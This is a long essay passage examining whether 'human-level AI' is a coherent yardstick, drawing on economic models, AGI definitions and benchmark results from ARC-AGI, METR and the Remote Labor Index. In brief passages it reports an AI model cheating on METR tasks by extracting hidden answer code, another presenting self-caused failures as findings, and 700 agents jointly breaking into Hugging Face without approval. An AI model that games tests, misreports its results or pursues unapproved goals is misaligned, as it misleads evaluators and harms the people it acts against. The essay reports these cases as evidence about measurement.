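In their example, six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers score the reverse. The product needs both skills, so a firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which stays close to the lower score. A coder working alone has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills and has a competence of 5. Imas and colleagues call this advantage "mosaic intelligence". They also include two coordinators who score 1 at each task. The coordinators would come last in any test of individuals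 and earn 0.70 working alone, but they earn 2.41 in a team because they make everyone else more productive.

If *c* is the average coordination of a firm's members, its best size is

1.75 ÷ (1 − *c*) − 1.

The coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, so their best firm has six members. With a score of 0.95 it would have 34 members, and with 0.99 it would have 174. Above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker. People stay below that threshold because their attention is limited, information gets lost when they hand over work, and each has a career to look after. Copies of an AI model could in principle pass on everything they were working on and pursue the same goal.

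Imas and colleagues then add AI to two markets, one very large and one small. A firm can run as many copies of the AI as it likes at a fixed cost per copy.

| Kind of AI | How it compares | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Matches the average individual in competence and coordination | All 14 people keep their jobs, but specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30 |
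| Supercompetent | Better than everyone at both tasks, but below the coordination threshold | AI firms still have about seven copies, and coordinators (0.48) now earn more than specialists (0.39) |
| Supercooperative | Modest task skills, but above the coordination threshold | One giant AI firm takes over the large market, specialists work in the small one, and some coordinators lose their jobs |
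| Superintelligent | Better than everyone at both tasks and above the coordination threshold | One giant AI firm takes over the large market, specialists work in the small one, and coordinators lose their jobs |

Even with no delay in adoption, AI that matches the average individual leaves employment unchanged in the model, but it reduces wages by about 30% for specialists and 46% for coordinators. If this is right, human-level performance could be a reasonable lower bound for AI's effects on pay but a poor one for its effects on jobs. Imas expects AI's impact to appear in wages before employment or market structure.

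The numbers are illustrative, and the authors stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts. Their minimal AGI is a weak version of human-level AI. It matches the average competence of individuals working alone, which is only 1.69 because nearly all of them are terrible at one of the two tasks. Under the strictest definition, human-level AI would match the best coder, the best writer and the best coordinator at once. By the paper's formula, each copy of that system would produce about 44 units in a firm of optimal size, compared with 13 for a member of the best human team. The reassuring result about jobs therefore depends heavily on defining human-level AI loosely.

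The model also includes only one kind of AI, so every copy has the same weaknesses. If one developer sold an AI that excelled at coding and another sold one that excelled at writing, AI firms could combine them, as human firms combine people with different strengths. Infobae reports that Imas and colleagues tested 100 people in six subjects and found that pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. A similar test with pairs of different AI models would show whether people have an advantage in combining strengths.

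The evidence on how well AI agents coordinate is mixed. Imas and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which groups of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks and adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39% to 70% worse. Those results are old for this field, but in September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown still gave coordination between agents less than 10% of the credit for recent breakthroughs.

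The attack on Hugging Face suggests the opposite. The 700 agents divided up the break-in and succeeded, so they coordinated rather well, even if nobody approved the goal. Imas and colleagues treat the attack as a breakdown because the agents didn't stick to their assigned tasks. Infobae suggests that agents can already coordinate when they find out immediately whether something has worked, though these agents also got in each other's way. Running a company provides much less of that feedback.

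The model also provides an answer to the diffusion argument. In one version, people refuse to work for less than 1, and AI coordination gradually improves while its task skills stay the same. When coordination reaches about 0.85, well below the threshold of 1, AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only firms, and the number of employed specialists drops from twelve to zero. The human firms lose their customers without any of them adopting AI or reorganising. Similarly, if a new insurer without a Friday committee took an old insurer's business, it wouldn't matter how long the old insurer took to abolish its own committee. The new insurer would still need a licence and customers willing to trust it, though.

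## The case that human level is not a single quantity

Estimates of what will follow when AI reaches human level, large or small, depend on there being such a level. Some critics think there isn't one. A lorry can pull far more than a horse but can't cross a stream or find its own way home, so it makes little sense to ask whether lorries have reached horse level. These critics think it makes little more sense to ask whether AI has reached human level.

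### People as a yardstick

People's abilities are uneven too. A gifted surgeon may be bad at remembering names, and a novelist may need a calculator to split a bill. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that definitions of AGI which require a wide range of skills overlook the fact that some people are more versatile than others.

A single number still works fairly well for people, because those who are good at one cognitive task tend to be good at others. A pupil who reads well, for example, is probably above average at maths, though many are not. Psychologists call this pattern the "positive manifold", and *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes a well-known theory that explains it with one general factor common to all cognitive tasks.

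What "average" means also depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. Suppose a test covers ten abilities, and scores on each follow a bell curve. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median on all ten. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, one in 11 would. Even in that second case, a machine that beat the human median on all ten would do something that about nine people in ten can't, though each of its scores might look ordinary.

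Machine abilities don't have to go together. A pocket calculator multiplies perfectly but can't read. Language models are less extreme, and *A Definition of AGI* cites research showing that many of their abilities improve together as developers use more computing power to train them. But this correlation only helps to rank models against each other. Their scores could correlate perfectly even if every model were superhuman at arithmetic and unable to remember the previous day.

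In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people aren't generally intelligent. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything another agent can learn. People fail this test because even narrow programs can do things no unaided person can, such as telling from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes, or working out a password from the sound of typing. He also borrows a thought experiment from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres connect each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut and reconnected them in a random order, even in infancy, LeCun thinks the brain would never learn to see properly, although it would still receive all the information.

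This is a very demanding standard, and an estimate of AI's impact doesn't need it. An analyst can ask what would happen if machines matched people's abilities, without claiming that people can do everything. Yampolskiy's argument matters more for testing. People build intelligence tests from tasks that people can attempt, so a system could have important abilities that no such test would reveal.

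Yampolskiy also argues that AGI, as he defines it, is the same as superintelligence, so there can be no slow transition from one to the other. But this follows only from his definition, and progress beyond human level could still be slow. A system might match people in 2030 and need another twenty years to learn everything else, and he would call it AGI only at the end of that period.

### AGI as a research goal

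Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, conclude that researchers should aim at something else. They name six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same word for different goals and believe they agree.
- **Supercharging bad science:** a vague concept makes claims hard to test, so researchers can present almost any result as progress.
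- **Presuming value-neutrality:** researchers treat a choice about which abilities matter as purely technical.
- **Goal lottery:** money, fashion or luck decides what people work on, as when researchers chase the top score on a popular benchmark.
- **Generality debt:** developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- **Normalized exclusion:** the remaining trap, which fits with their call for more disciplines and communities to help set the goals.

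They also recommend that researchers make their goals specific and pursue several at once.

Someone could accept all this and still use human-level AI as a thought experiment, just as a council can plan for a flood without wanting one. But at least two of the traps also affect impact estimates. The argument over whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI showed how little people agreed on what the term meant. And an analyst who counts only paid work gives no weight to a parent looking after a child at home, which takes a good deal of skill. Leaving out unpaid work is a judgement about what matters, even if it looks like a technical convenience.

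Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't think disagreement about a concept makes it useless. They point out that people also disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, and that open disagreement can be healthy. This suggests a modest remedy for impact estimates, which is for analysts to state which abilities they mean by "human level" and why they chose them.

### Who the humans in human baselines are

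Even with an agreed definition of human level, someone has to measure what people can do. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that AI researchers usually do this badly. They often test whoever is easiest to find, such as graduate students, colleagues or people recruited online. A 2025 review led by Kevin Wei, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper, found small samples, different question sets for people and models, and results published with no indication of uncertainty.

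Human baselines from small samples can be very misleading. If 20 people try a question and half get it right, the true success rate for people like them could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. With 189 people, the range narrows to 43% to 57%. A model that scored 60% might be well above or well below human level based on the smaller study, but would probably be above it based on the larger one.

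The choice of people and tasks can also change whether AI scores above or below humans. Romero and colleagues mention a set of PhD-level science questions on which experts averaged about 70% and leading models scored 85% to 88%. In tests where AI agents had to carry out searches, however, the best systems reached 50% to 70% of human performance.

Human performance also depends on preparation and incentives. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI had nearly three times the effect of ordinary people, but only about 1.6 times that of elite debaters who were paid to prepare and could win a prize.

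Time limits cause a similar problem. One test that Romero and colleagues use, from a large British health study called UK Biobank, gave people two minutes to answer 13 reasoning questions, or about nine seconds each. A model might beat their scores just by reading faster, without reasoning any better.

The Google DeepMind proposal *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. It acknowledges that this is awkward in practice. Psychologists usually take tools away from the people they test, but many AI systems have built-in tools that outsiders may be unable to remove.

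### A scale based on the whole world

Romero and colleagues want to keep using people as the reference but stop comparing AI with "the human average" on one benchmark. They rate what a question demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention, several kinds of knowledge, and "volume", which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it.

They began with questions that people had already answered in international school tests, the UK Biobank study and other research. A language model rated how much each question demanded on each scale, using a public set of rules. Language models also estimated what share of the whole world's population would answer each question correctly, given who had taken the test and how well they had done. Romero and colleagues then converted that share, *p*, into a level:

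level = −log_*B*(*p*)

If *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. For example, one school question gives a formula relating the length of a man's pace to his steps per minute, then asks how fast he walks. Of the 15-year-olds tested, 19% got it right. If a model estimated that 10% of people worldwide would get it right, the question would be at level 1.

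An evaluator can then give questions of known levels to a school class or an AI system and see how far up each scale it gets. Romero and colleagues suggest that the 15-year-olds might be well above the world average at monitoring their own thinking but below it in everyday knowledge. They also report that current AI systems compare better with people on knowledge than on other abilities, though the paper focuses on the scales rather than on scoring particular systems.

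Its clearest finding is that the steps on different scales aren't the same size. Moving up one level reduces the share of people who succeed by a factor of about 32 for volume, 5 for knowledge and 1.6 for comprehension. Moving up two levels therefore reduces that share about a thousandfold for volume but less than threefold for comprehension, so averaging the uncorrected levels would be meaningless. These figures are rough. On the social reasoning scale, questions rated harder even seemed to be easier, probably because there were too few hard ones.

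The least certain step is estimating how the whole world would do, because nobody has tested the whole world. Romero and colleagues checked a simpler version of this step. They told language models how one group had done on a test, such as the test-takers from one country, and asked how everyone who took the test had done. On an online reasoning test, the models were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Assuming that everyone did as well as the group would have been wrong by about 7 points.

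On an international school test, however, the models' estimates were off by 12 to 16 points. The simple assumption was off by about 13 and gave a more accurate ranking of the questions by difficulty. The models' estimates were best for English-speaking countries and almost unrelated to the real results for a set of countries that included Singapore, Finland and Egypt. Using a current language model to correct a biased sample could therefore make the baseline worse.

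The whole world may also be the wrong reference. It includes babies and people with dementia, so Romero and colleagues acknowledge that AI may reach this "human level" more easily than the level of healthy, educated adults. They reply that the choice matters little once the scale is fixed, just as nobody cares how the first metre was chosen. That is true for comparing two systems, or a system with a particular group of people, but it doesn't help newspaper readers who take "above human level" to mean better than a colleague.

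### Two profiles of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 others, takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
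| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

*A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be very unusual in a person. In August 2026, the paper's website still had scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its results don't show what GPT-6 Astra can do.

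Burnell and colleagues list a different set of ten abilities: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. They would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, and publish the percentage of people it outperformed on each ability, without adding the results together.

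So far, they have drawn these profiles only for imaginary systems. They say that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and that companies may have trained their models on many of the existing tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the framework and launched a competition to build better tests.

The two proposals could give the same system quite different scores. Suppose an AI assistant keeps a searchable diary and reads the relevant pages before each conversation. *A Definition of AGI* would probably treat the diary as a "contortion", a strength that hides a weakness, because the assistant still can't form lasting memories. Burnell and colleagues would count the diary, because they judge what a system achieves rather than how it does so, and would test it with its built-in tools. Their approach seems better for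 predicting effects, since a customer cares only whether the assistant remembers an earlier complaint. But the weakness could reappear after a year, when the diary has grown too long to search reliably.

Established psychology doesn't remove the need for such choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory behind the Hendrycks list supplies the abilities, but somebody still has to decide how to adapt human tests for machines, how much weight to give each ability and how to combine the scores.

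### What an average hides

The invented systems below have four abilities, each scored out of 100. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together.

| System | Reading | Reasoning | Writing | Remembering | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 75.25 | 32 |

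A and B have the same average, but a law firm couldn't use them in the same way. A would make mistakes throughout a six-month case, while B would write superb letters but forget the client from one day to the next. *A Definition of AGI* similarly warns that a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia, and it recommends publishing the whole profile of scores.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps a single number but penalises unevenness. He uses the formula

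(average of score^*p*)^(1/*p*)

where *p* = 1 gives the ordinary average and lower values give more weight to the worst scores. Averaging the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1 reduces GPT-4 from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (He starts GPT-5 one point above its published total.)

The result depends a lot on how Fourati treats zeros. At *p* = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, as with system B. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If he had used 1%, it would have been about 39%. Nobody can measure the difference between a memory score of 1% and one of almost zero, so a result that depends on that difference isn't very informative.

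Fourati also notes that GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because a summary of ten abilities need not match the score on one kind of puzzle.

Economists use the same formula to model bottlenecks, and choose *p* according to how easily one task can make up for another. This suggests that the best value of *p* depends on the job. Translating a letter takes almost no long-term memory, so B's zero for memory hardly matters there, but it would make B unfit to be a family doctor.

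### Whether a profile can replace the baseline

The main argument for keeping a rough human reference is that everybody knows roughly what people can do. Romero and colleagues consider this especially important for policymakers and the public. A minister would probably have a better idea what to expect from a system after hearing that it works like a competent junior lawyer than after hearing that it has reached level 4 in quantitative reasoning.

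The objection to a single level is also weaker against the strict definition of human-level AI, which requires a system to do every cognitive task at least as well as the chosen people. A system that meets this standard is at human level however anyone weights the tasks. The objection is stronger against definitions that say "most tasks", because the count depends on how finely one divides the work. Answering email could be one task or thirty. The objection is strongest for a system that is far above people at some tasks and far below them at others, because whether it counts as human-level then depends on how the tasks are weighted.

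A profile of abilities seems more useful than a single level for anyone who sets a separate threshold for each effect of AI, because it tracks the abilities each effect requires. *A Definition of AGI* defines "pandemic AI" and "cyberwarfare AI" separately from AGI, by what each could do, and notes that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. A law could refer to either kind of system without mentioning AGI.

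A profile of abilities is much less useful than a single human level for estimating the size of an effect. Karnofsky could turn 300 million copies into a share of the world's workforce because he treated each copy as a person. Doing the same with a profile's ten percentages would require knowing which abilities every job needs. *A Definition of AGI* doesn't claim to predict automation directly, and Burnell and colleagues think anyone deploying a system should also test it on the actual work.

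The scales that Romero and colleagues use could provide part of the missing link, because they describe tasks and systems in the same units. A system that manages only level 2 attention will probably fail a task that demands level 4. But the ratings so far are for short written questions, which are very different from a claims handler's working week. None of the 18 scales measures long-term memory, so they might miss GPT-5's most obvious weakness.

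Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a single number based on jobs rather than abilities. According to *Pathways to AGI*, an AI passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer hires it after a trial without knowing it is an AI. He would call AI transformative once it can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Employers and ministers could both understand this measure, and it allows for uneven abilities because it depends only on whether the work is good enough.

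However, the Baumol effect could change the weights as AI spreads. If translation became almost free, it would count for less of the total, so AI could take over one job after another while the measured share hardly rose. Anyone using the test would need to fix the weights in advance, for example at 2025 wages, and accept that new kinds of work wouldn't be counted.

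## Evidence on whether AI skills are approaching the human pattern

The choice of weights matters more if AI systems' skills remain uneven. If a model's weakest skills catch up with people's, "human-level" will usefully describe real systems, at least as a minimum. If they stay far behind while its strongest skills move further ahead, the term may never describe any real system.

In an interview that R&D World covered in 2026, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said he expected AI to stay uneven, but its "floor" to rise high enough for almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. He called himself "70 to 80% there" on AGI. In the same article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls AI's weaknesses structural. He says he wrote in 1998 that systems of this kind struggle with anything unlike their training material, and he thinks they still do.

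### Jagged intelligence

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for this unevenness. "Some things work extremely well (by human standards) while some things fail catastrophically," he wrote in a 2024 post quoted by The Indian Express, and it isn't always obvious which is which. He contrasted this with people, whose abilities tend to be correlated.

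Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several leading chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk, which would be sensible advice for almost any other errand at that distance but would leave the car at home. A few months earlier, AI from Google and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

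One silly answer is weak evidence of unevenness, since people also fall for trick questions and a developer could probably fix this error quickly. The way developers train models is a better reason to expect it. Models first learn patterns from text and code on the internet, which records little of what people do with cars. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts thousands of problems and learns which methods lead to the right answer. This works well for maths and programming because software can check the answers. It is much harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was good.

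A lot depends on transfer, or how far skill at automatically checkable tasks carries over to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review called this the central question. If transfer is strong, weak skills will improve along with strong ones, as Brockman expects. If it is weak, developers will have to find and fix weaknesses one at a time, and a system might be superhuman at mathematics for years before anyone could trust its judgement about research.

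### Weaknesses that have shrunk

The best evidence for Brockman's view is AI's progress on puzzles that ordinary people can solve. In March 2026, the AI researcher François Chollet and the nonprofit ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of hundreds of game-like puzzles with no instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Untrained people can solve all of the puzzles. ARC Prize reported that the best AI score was about 0.5% at release, and that Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July.

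In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, passes it each new screen and manages what it can look back at. OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9%, which Astra achieved on a "Provider Adapter" harness that uses OpenAI's own features to manage what the model can look back at. Rival developers can't use that harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize also found that Astra played more efficiently than the human benchmark on 96% of levels.

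The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing models, because they all get the same help. The 99.9% may be closer to what a customer would get, since customers buy a model together with its software. By either figure, a gap that was almost total in March had mostly closed within six months. Scores on an earlier test, ARC-AGI-2, rose in a similar way. GPT-5 scored no more than 18% in 2025, and Google reported 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. The average person ARC Prize had tested scored about 60%. But both tests consist of closed puzzles with fixed rules, and ARC Prize's organisers warn that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove that a system is AGI.

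Everyday errands are another area where models used to do badly. OpenAI surveyed around 4,000 people about what they wanted help with, then had about 100 of them write tasks and scoring rules. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 49.3% on the resulting test and GPT-6 Astra scored 80%. Astra scored 98% at managing community volunteers before a flood. However, OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well a sensible friend would do.

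The most dramatic result is on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, but it is probably the least relevant to weak skills. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, and the newsletter Latent.Space reports 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The scores aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problems in between. There is also no obvious human score to compare them with, since few mathematicians, if any, could solve most of these problems outside their own field. Mathematics was already one of AI's best skills, so Astra's result made its profile less like that of a person, since anyone who could solve these problems would also know to bring the car to a car wash.

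### Success rates on longer tasks

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Its best-known figures use a success rate of 50%. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of only about four hours.

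METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. If 16 hours and four hours are both right, the curve has a convenient form:

odds of success = 16 hours ÷ length of task

The odds at four hours are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. Extending the same curve gives a rough idea of what more reliable work would look like.

| Success rate | Odds | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 hours |
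| 80% | 4 to 1 | 4 hours |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 10 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations and may be well off, but "16 hours" could give an employer who needs work to be right 99 times out of 100 a very wrong idea of what the model can do. The gap between the horizons also suggests that models' abilities are uneven. If only length determined success, a model would complete every task up to some length and none beyond it, and the 50% and 80% horizons would be the same. People fail at long tasks too, so some gap is normal, and it would help to know how large it is for them.

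On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, presumably with a 50% success rate, and that the length of tasks AI can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

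In the same update, models did much worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is some of the best evidence for weak transfer, because the same models' time horizons on checkable tasks keep doubling. The evidence would be stronger if METR had also given the design task to people, since experienced researchers also come up with many tests that aren't useful.

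Naam thinks even the checkable tasks make AI look far too capable. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The task lengths that other analysts have projected from general capability scores are 41 times as long as his estimate for Google and 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI.

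Much of that discrepancy could come from who was timed. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and someone who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Timing the same kind of person on both kinds of task could reduce the OpenAI discrepancy from 33 times to about three. Naam is aware of this and thinks the remaining gap is still important. It is, but it amounts to less than two doublings, or about six months of progress at the rate Faisal reports.

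### Uneven results inside one company

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is useful because it covers work that researchers wanted done. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the increase may reflect changes in which tasks researchers handed over (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026).

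The success rate varied far more by kind of work than by length. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 35% of assignments to launch one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, 43% for building research infrastructure and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. The last is the lowest of these rates, even though programming is usually considered one of AI's main strengths. A profile with a single score for "coding" would therefore hide some of the unevenness it was meant to show.

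In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from the work of their own organisation, Epoch AI, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but the researchers would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had handed it in.

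Astra's mistakes were odd for a good researcher to make. In one pilot experiment, it set the output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. But one task, making a basic chart, had to be removed because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. The paper expects the same to happen with more tasks, with AI going quite suddenly from being nearly useful to fully automating each one.

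A model can also get worse in some areas as its strengths improve. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what its user wanted, a fault he had thought was in the past. This is one commentator's impression, though he says most user feedback was also negative.

### Paid remote work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animations, audio and data analysis, and the freelancers reported spending 29 hours per project on average. Human judges compare each AI result with the freelancer's, and a model's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good.

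When the index launched in October 2025, the best system successfully completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 38 (15.8%) by July 2026. On 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 99 (41.3%), according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*. The Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people.

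A percentage can't keep doubling past 100, as Welingelichte Kringen points out, but the odds of success can. They rose about 27-fold in a little over a year, doubling roughly every two and a half months. At that rate, the best model would match freelancers on 90% of projects in about ten months. But this estimate depends almost entirely on Fable 5.2. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched freelancers on only 51 projects, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 50. Without Fable 5.2, the odds would have grown so slowly since July that reaching 90% would take about three years.

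Cost is a further reason for caution, because the July results were closer to human-level work at any cost than to human-level work at the price humans charge. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project in those tests. If it had spent that on all 240 projects, each of its 38 successes would have cost about $950, whereas clients had paid the freelancers around $600 per project. However, Fable 5 probably spent less than the limit on many projects, and Fable 5.2 succeeds more often, so the comparison may already favour AI.

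Other tests of paid work give quite different results. Brand and Burnham compared three of them in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (February 2026).

| Test | Kind of work | Average time for a person | Best AI score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |
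| Remote Labor Index | Mostly design, video and other multimedia | 29 hours | 4% |

On OpenAI's GDPval, experts judged AI's work to be at least as good as a professional's 74% of the time. OpenAI has since moved to a harder internal version, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor in November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

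AI did much better on GDPval's seven-hour tasks than on APEX-Agents' two-hour tasks. The tests are marked differently, so this isn't conclusive, but the Center for AI Safety found a similar pattern within the Remote Labor Index, where models were no more likely to fail at projects that had taken people longer. The models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly. Time horizons seem to be a good measure of AI's abilities in software but a poor one for work in general. An AI that can do some tasks that take people a week may therefore fail at others that take an afternoon.

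### How the tests can mislead

People who write tests often choose tasks because AI fails them, which makes AI look worse than it is at first and then seem to improve faster than it does. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of completing each of 1,000 tasks, and a researcher builds a test from the 400 it happened to fail. The model's starting score is zero, but if it took the test again, it would pass about 240 of the 400 tasks without having improved. Real failures are less random than this, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it probably contributes to the steep early rise in scores on many tests. The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem by using real commissions, but it has a different bias because it includes only work that judges can assess by looking or listening, and models have been weak at that kind of work.

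Developers can also train models on whatever a test measures. Hong, Burnham and Bye compare this to coaching a pupil for an exam. If a company sees a low score on animation and trains its next model on thousands of animations, the score will rise, but the higher score is weak evidence that the model has improved at the thousands of things nobody tests. This could make AI's skills look more human than they are, since the visible gaps would close first.

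Cheating also makes the results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it treated runs with cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may miss tasks it could have completed without cheating.

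Poor test conditions can make AI agents seem less capable than they are. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, some agents had only an hour per project and little of the right software. Agents now have up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. Part of the rise in scores since 2025 may come from these better conditions, but probably only a small part, because Claude Opus 4.5 had most of the improvements and still scored only about 4%.

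Long, realistic tasks are expensive to create and mark, so tests contain few of them, which makes their results uncertain, just as testing few people does. Even with 240 projects, a score of 41.3% is consistent with a true rate from 35% to 48%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are one project apart, so their order doesn't show which is better. The uncertainty is greater for horizons of weeks or months, because tasks that long are even rarer.

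Automatic marking would allow larger tests, but it isn't accurate enough yet. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to agree with people on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human judges had given it 6.3%. One project shows how a judge can overrate the work. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made by an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, which a judge could only notice by opening the 3D file.

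All three tests of paid work also leave out most of the work around a task, such as asking a client what "more modern" means or discovering halfway through that two departments want different things. The AI gets a complete brief and hands in one result. A score of 41% on the Remote Labor Index therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of remote work. Brand and Burnham conclude that even perfect scores would mean people delegating and checking more, rather than AI replacing whole jobs.

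### How long systems stay near human level

Even if the weak skills catch up, human level would be a poor description of AI systems that passed through it quickly. Goertzel told Musser that human level is "an arbitrary point."

AI Impacts has compiled histories of how long AI took to go from the level of a human beginner to surpassing the best people. Chess programs took about half a century, and Go programs took more than thirty years. Image classifiers, which label what is in a photograph, took about three years. Judging by these cases, a skill might stay in the human range for anywhere from a few years to several decades.

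Recent tests suggest that AI is more often moving quickly through the range of human ability. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to 62.7% in six months, and the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months. ARC-AGI-3 covers the distance from below human ability to ordinary human ability, while FrontierMath starts at a level few people ever reach. Developers have also worked hard on the skills that both tests measure. On METR's judgement tasks, models may improve for many years before they beat the best people, as happened in chess.

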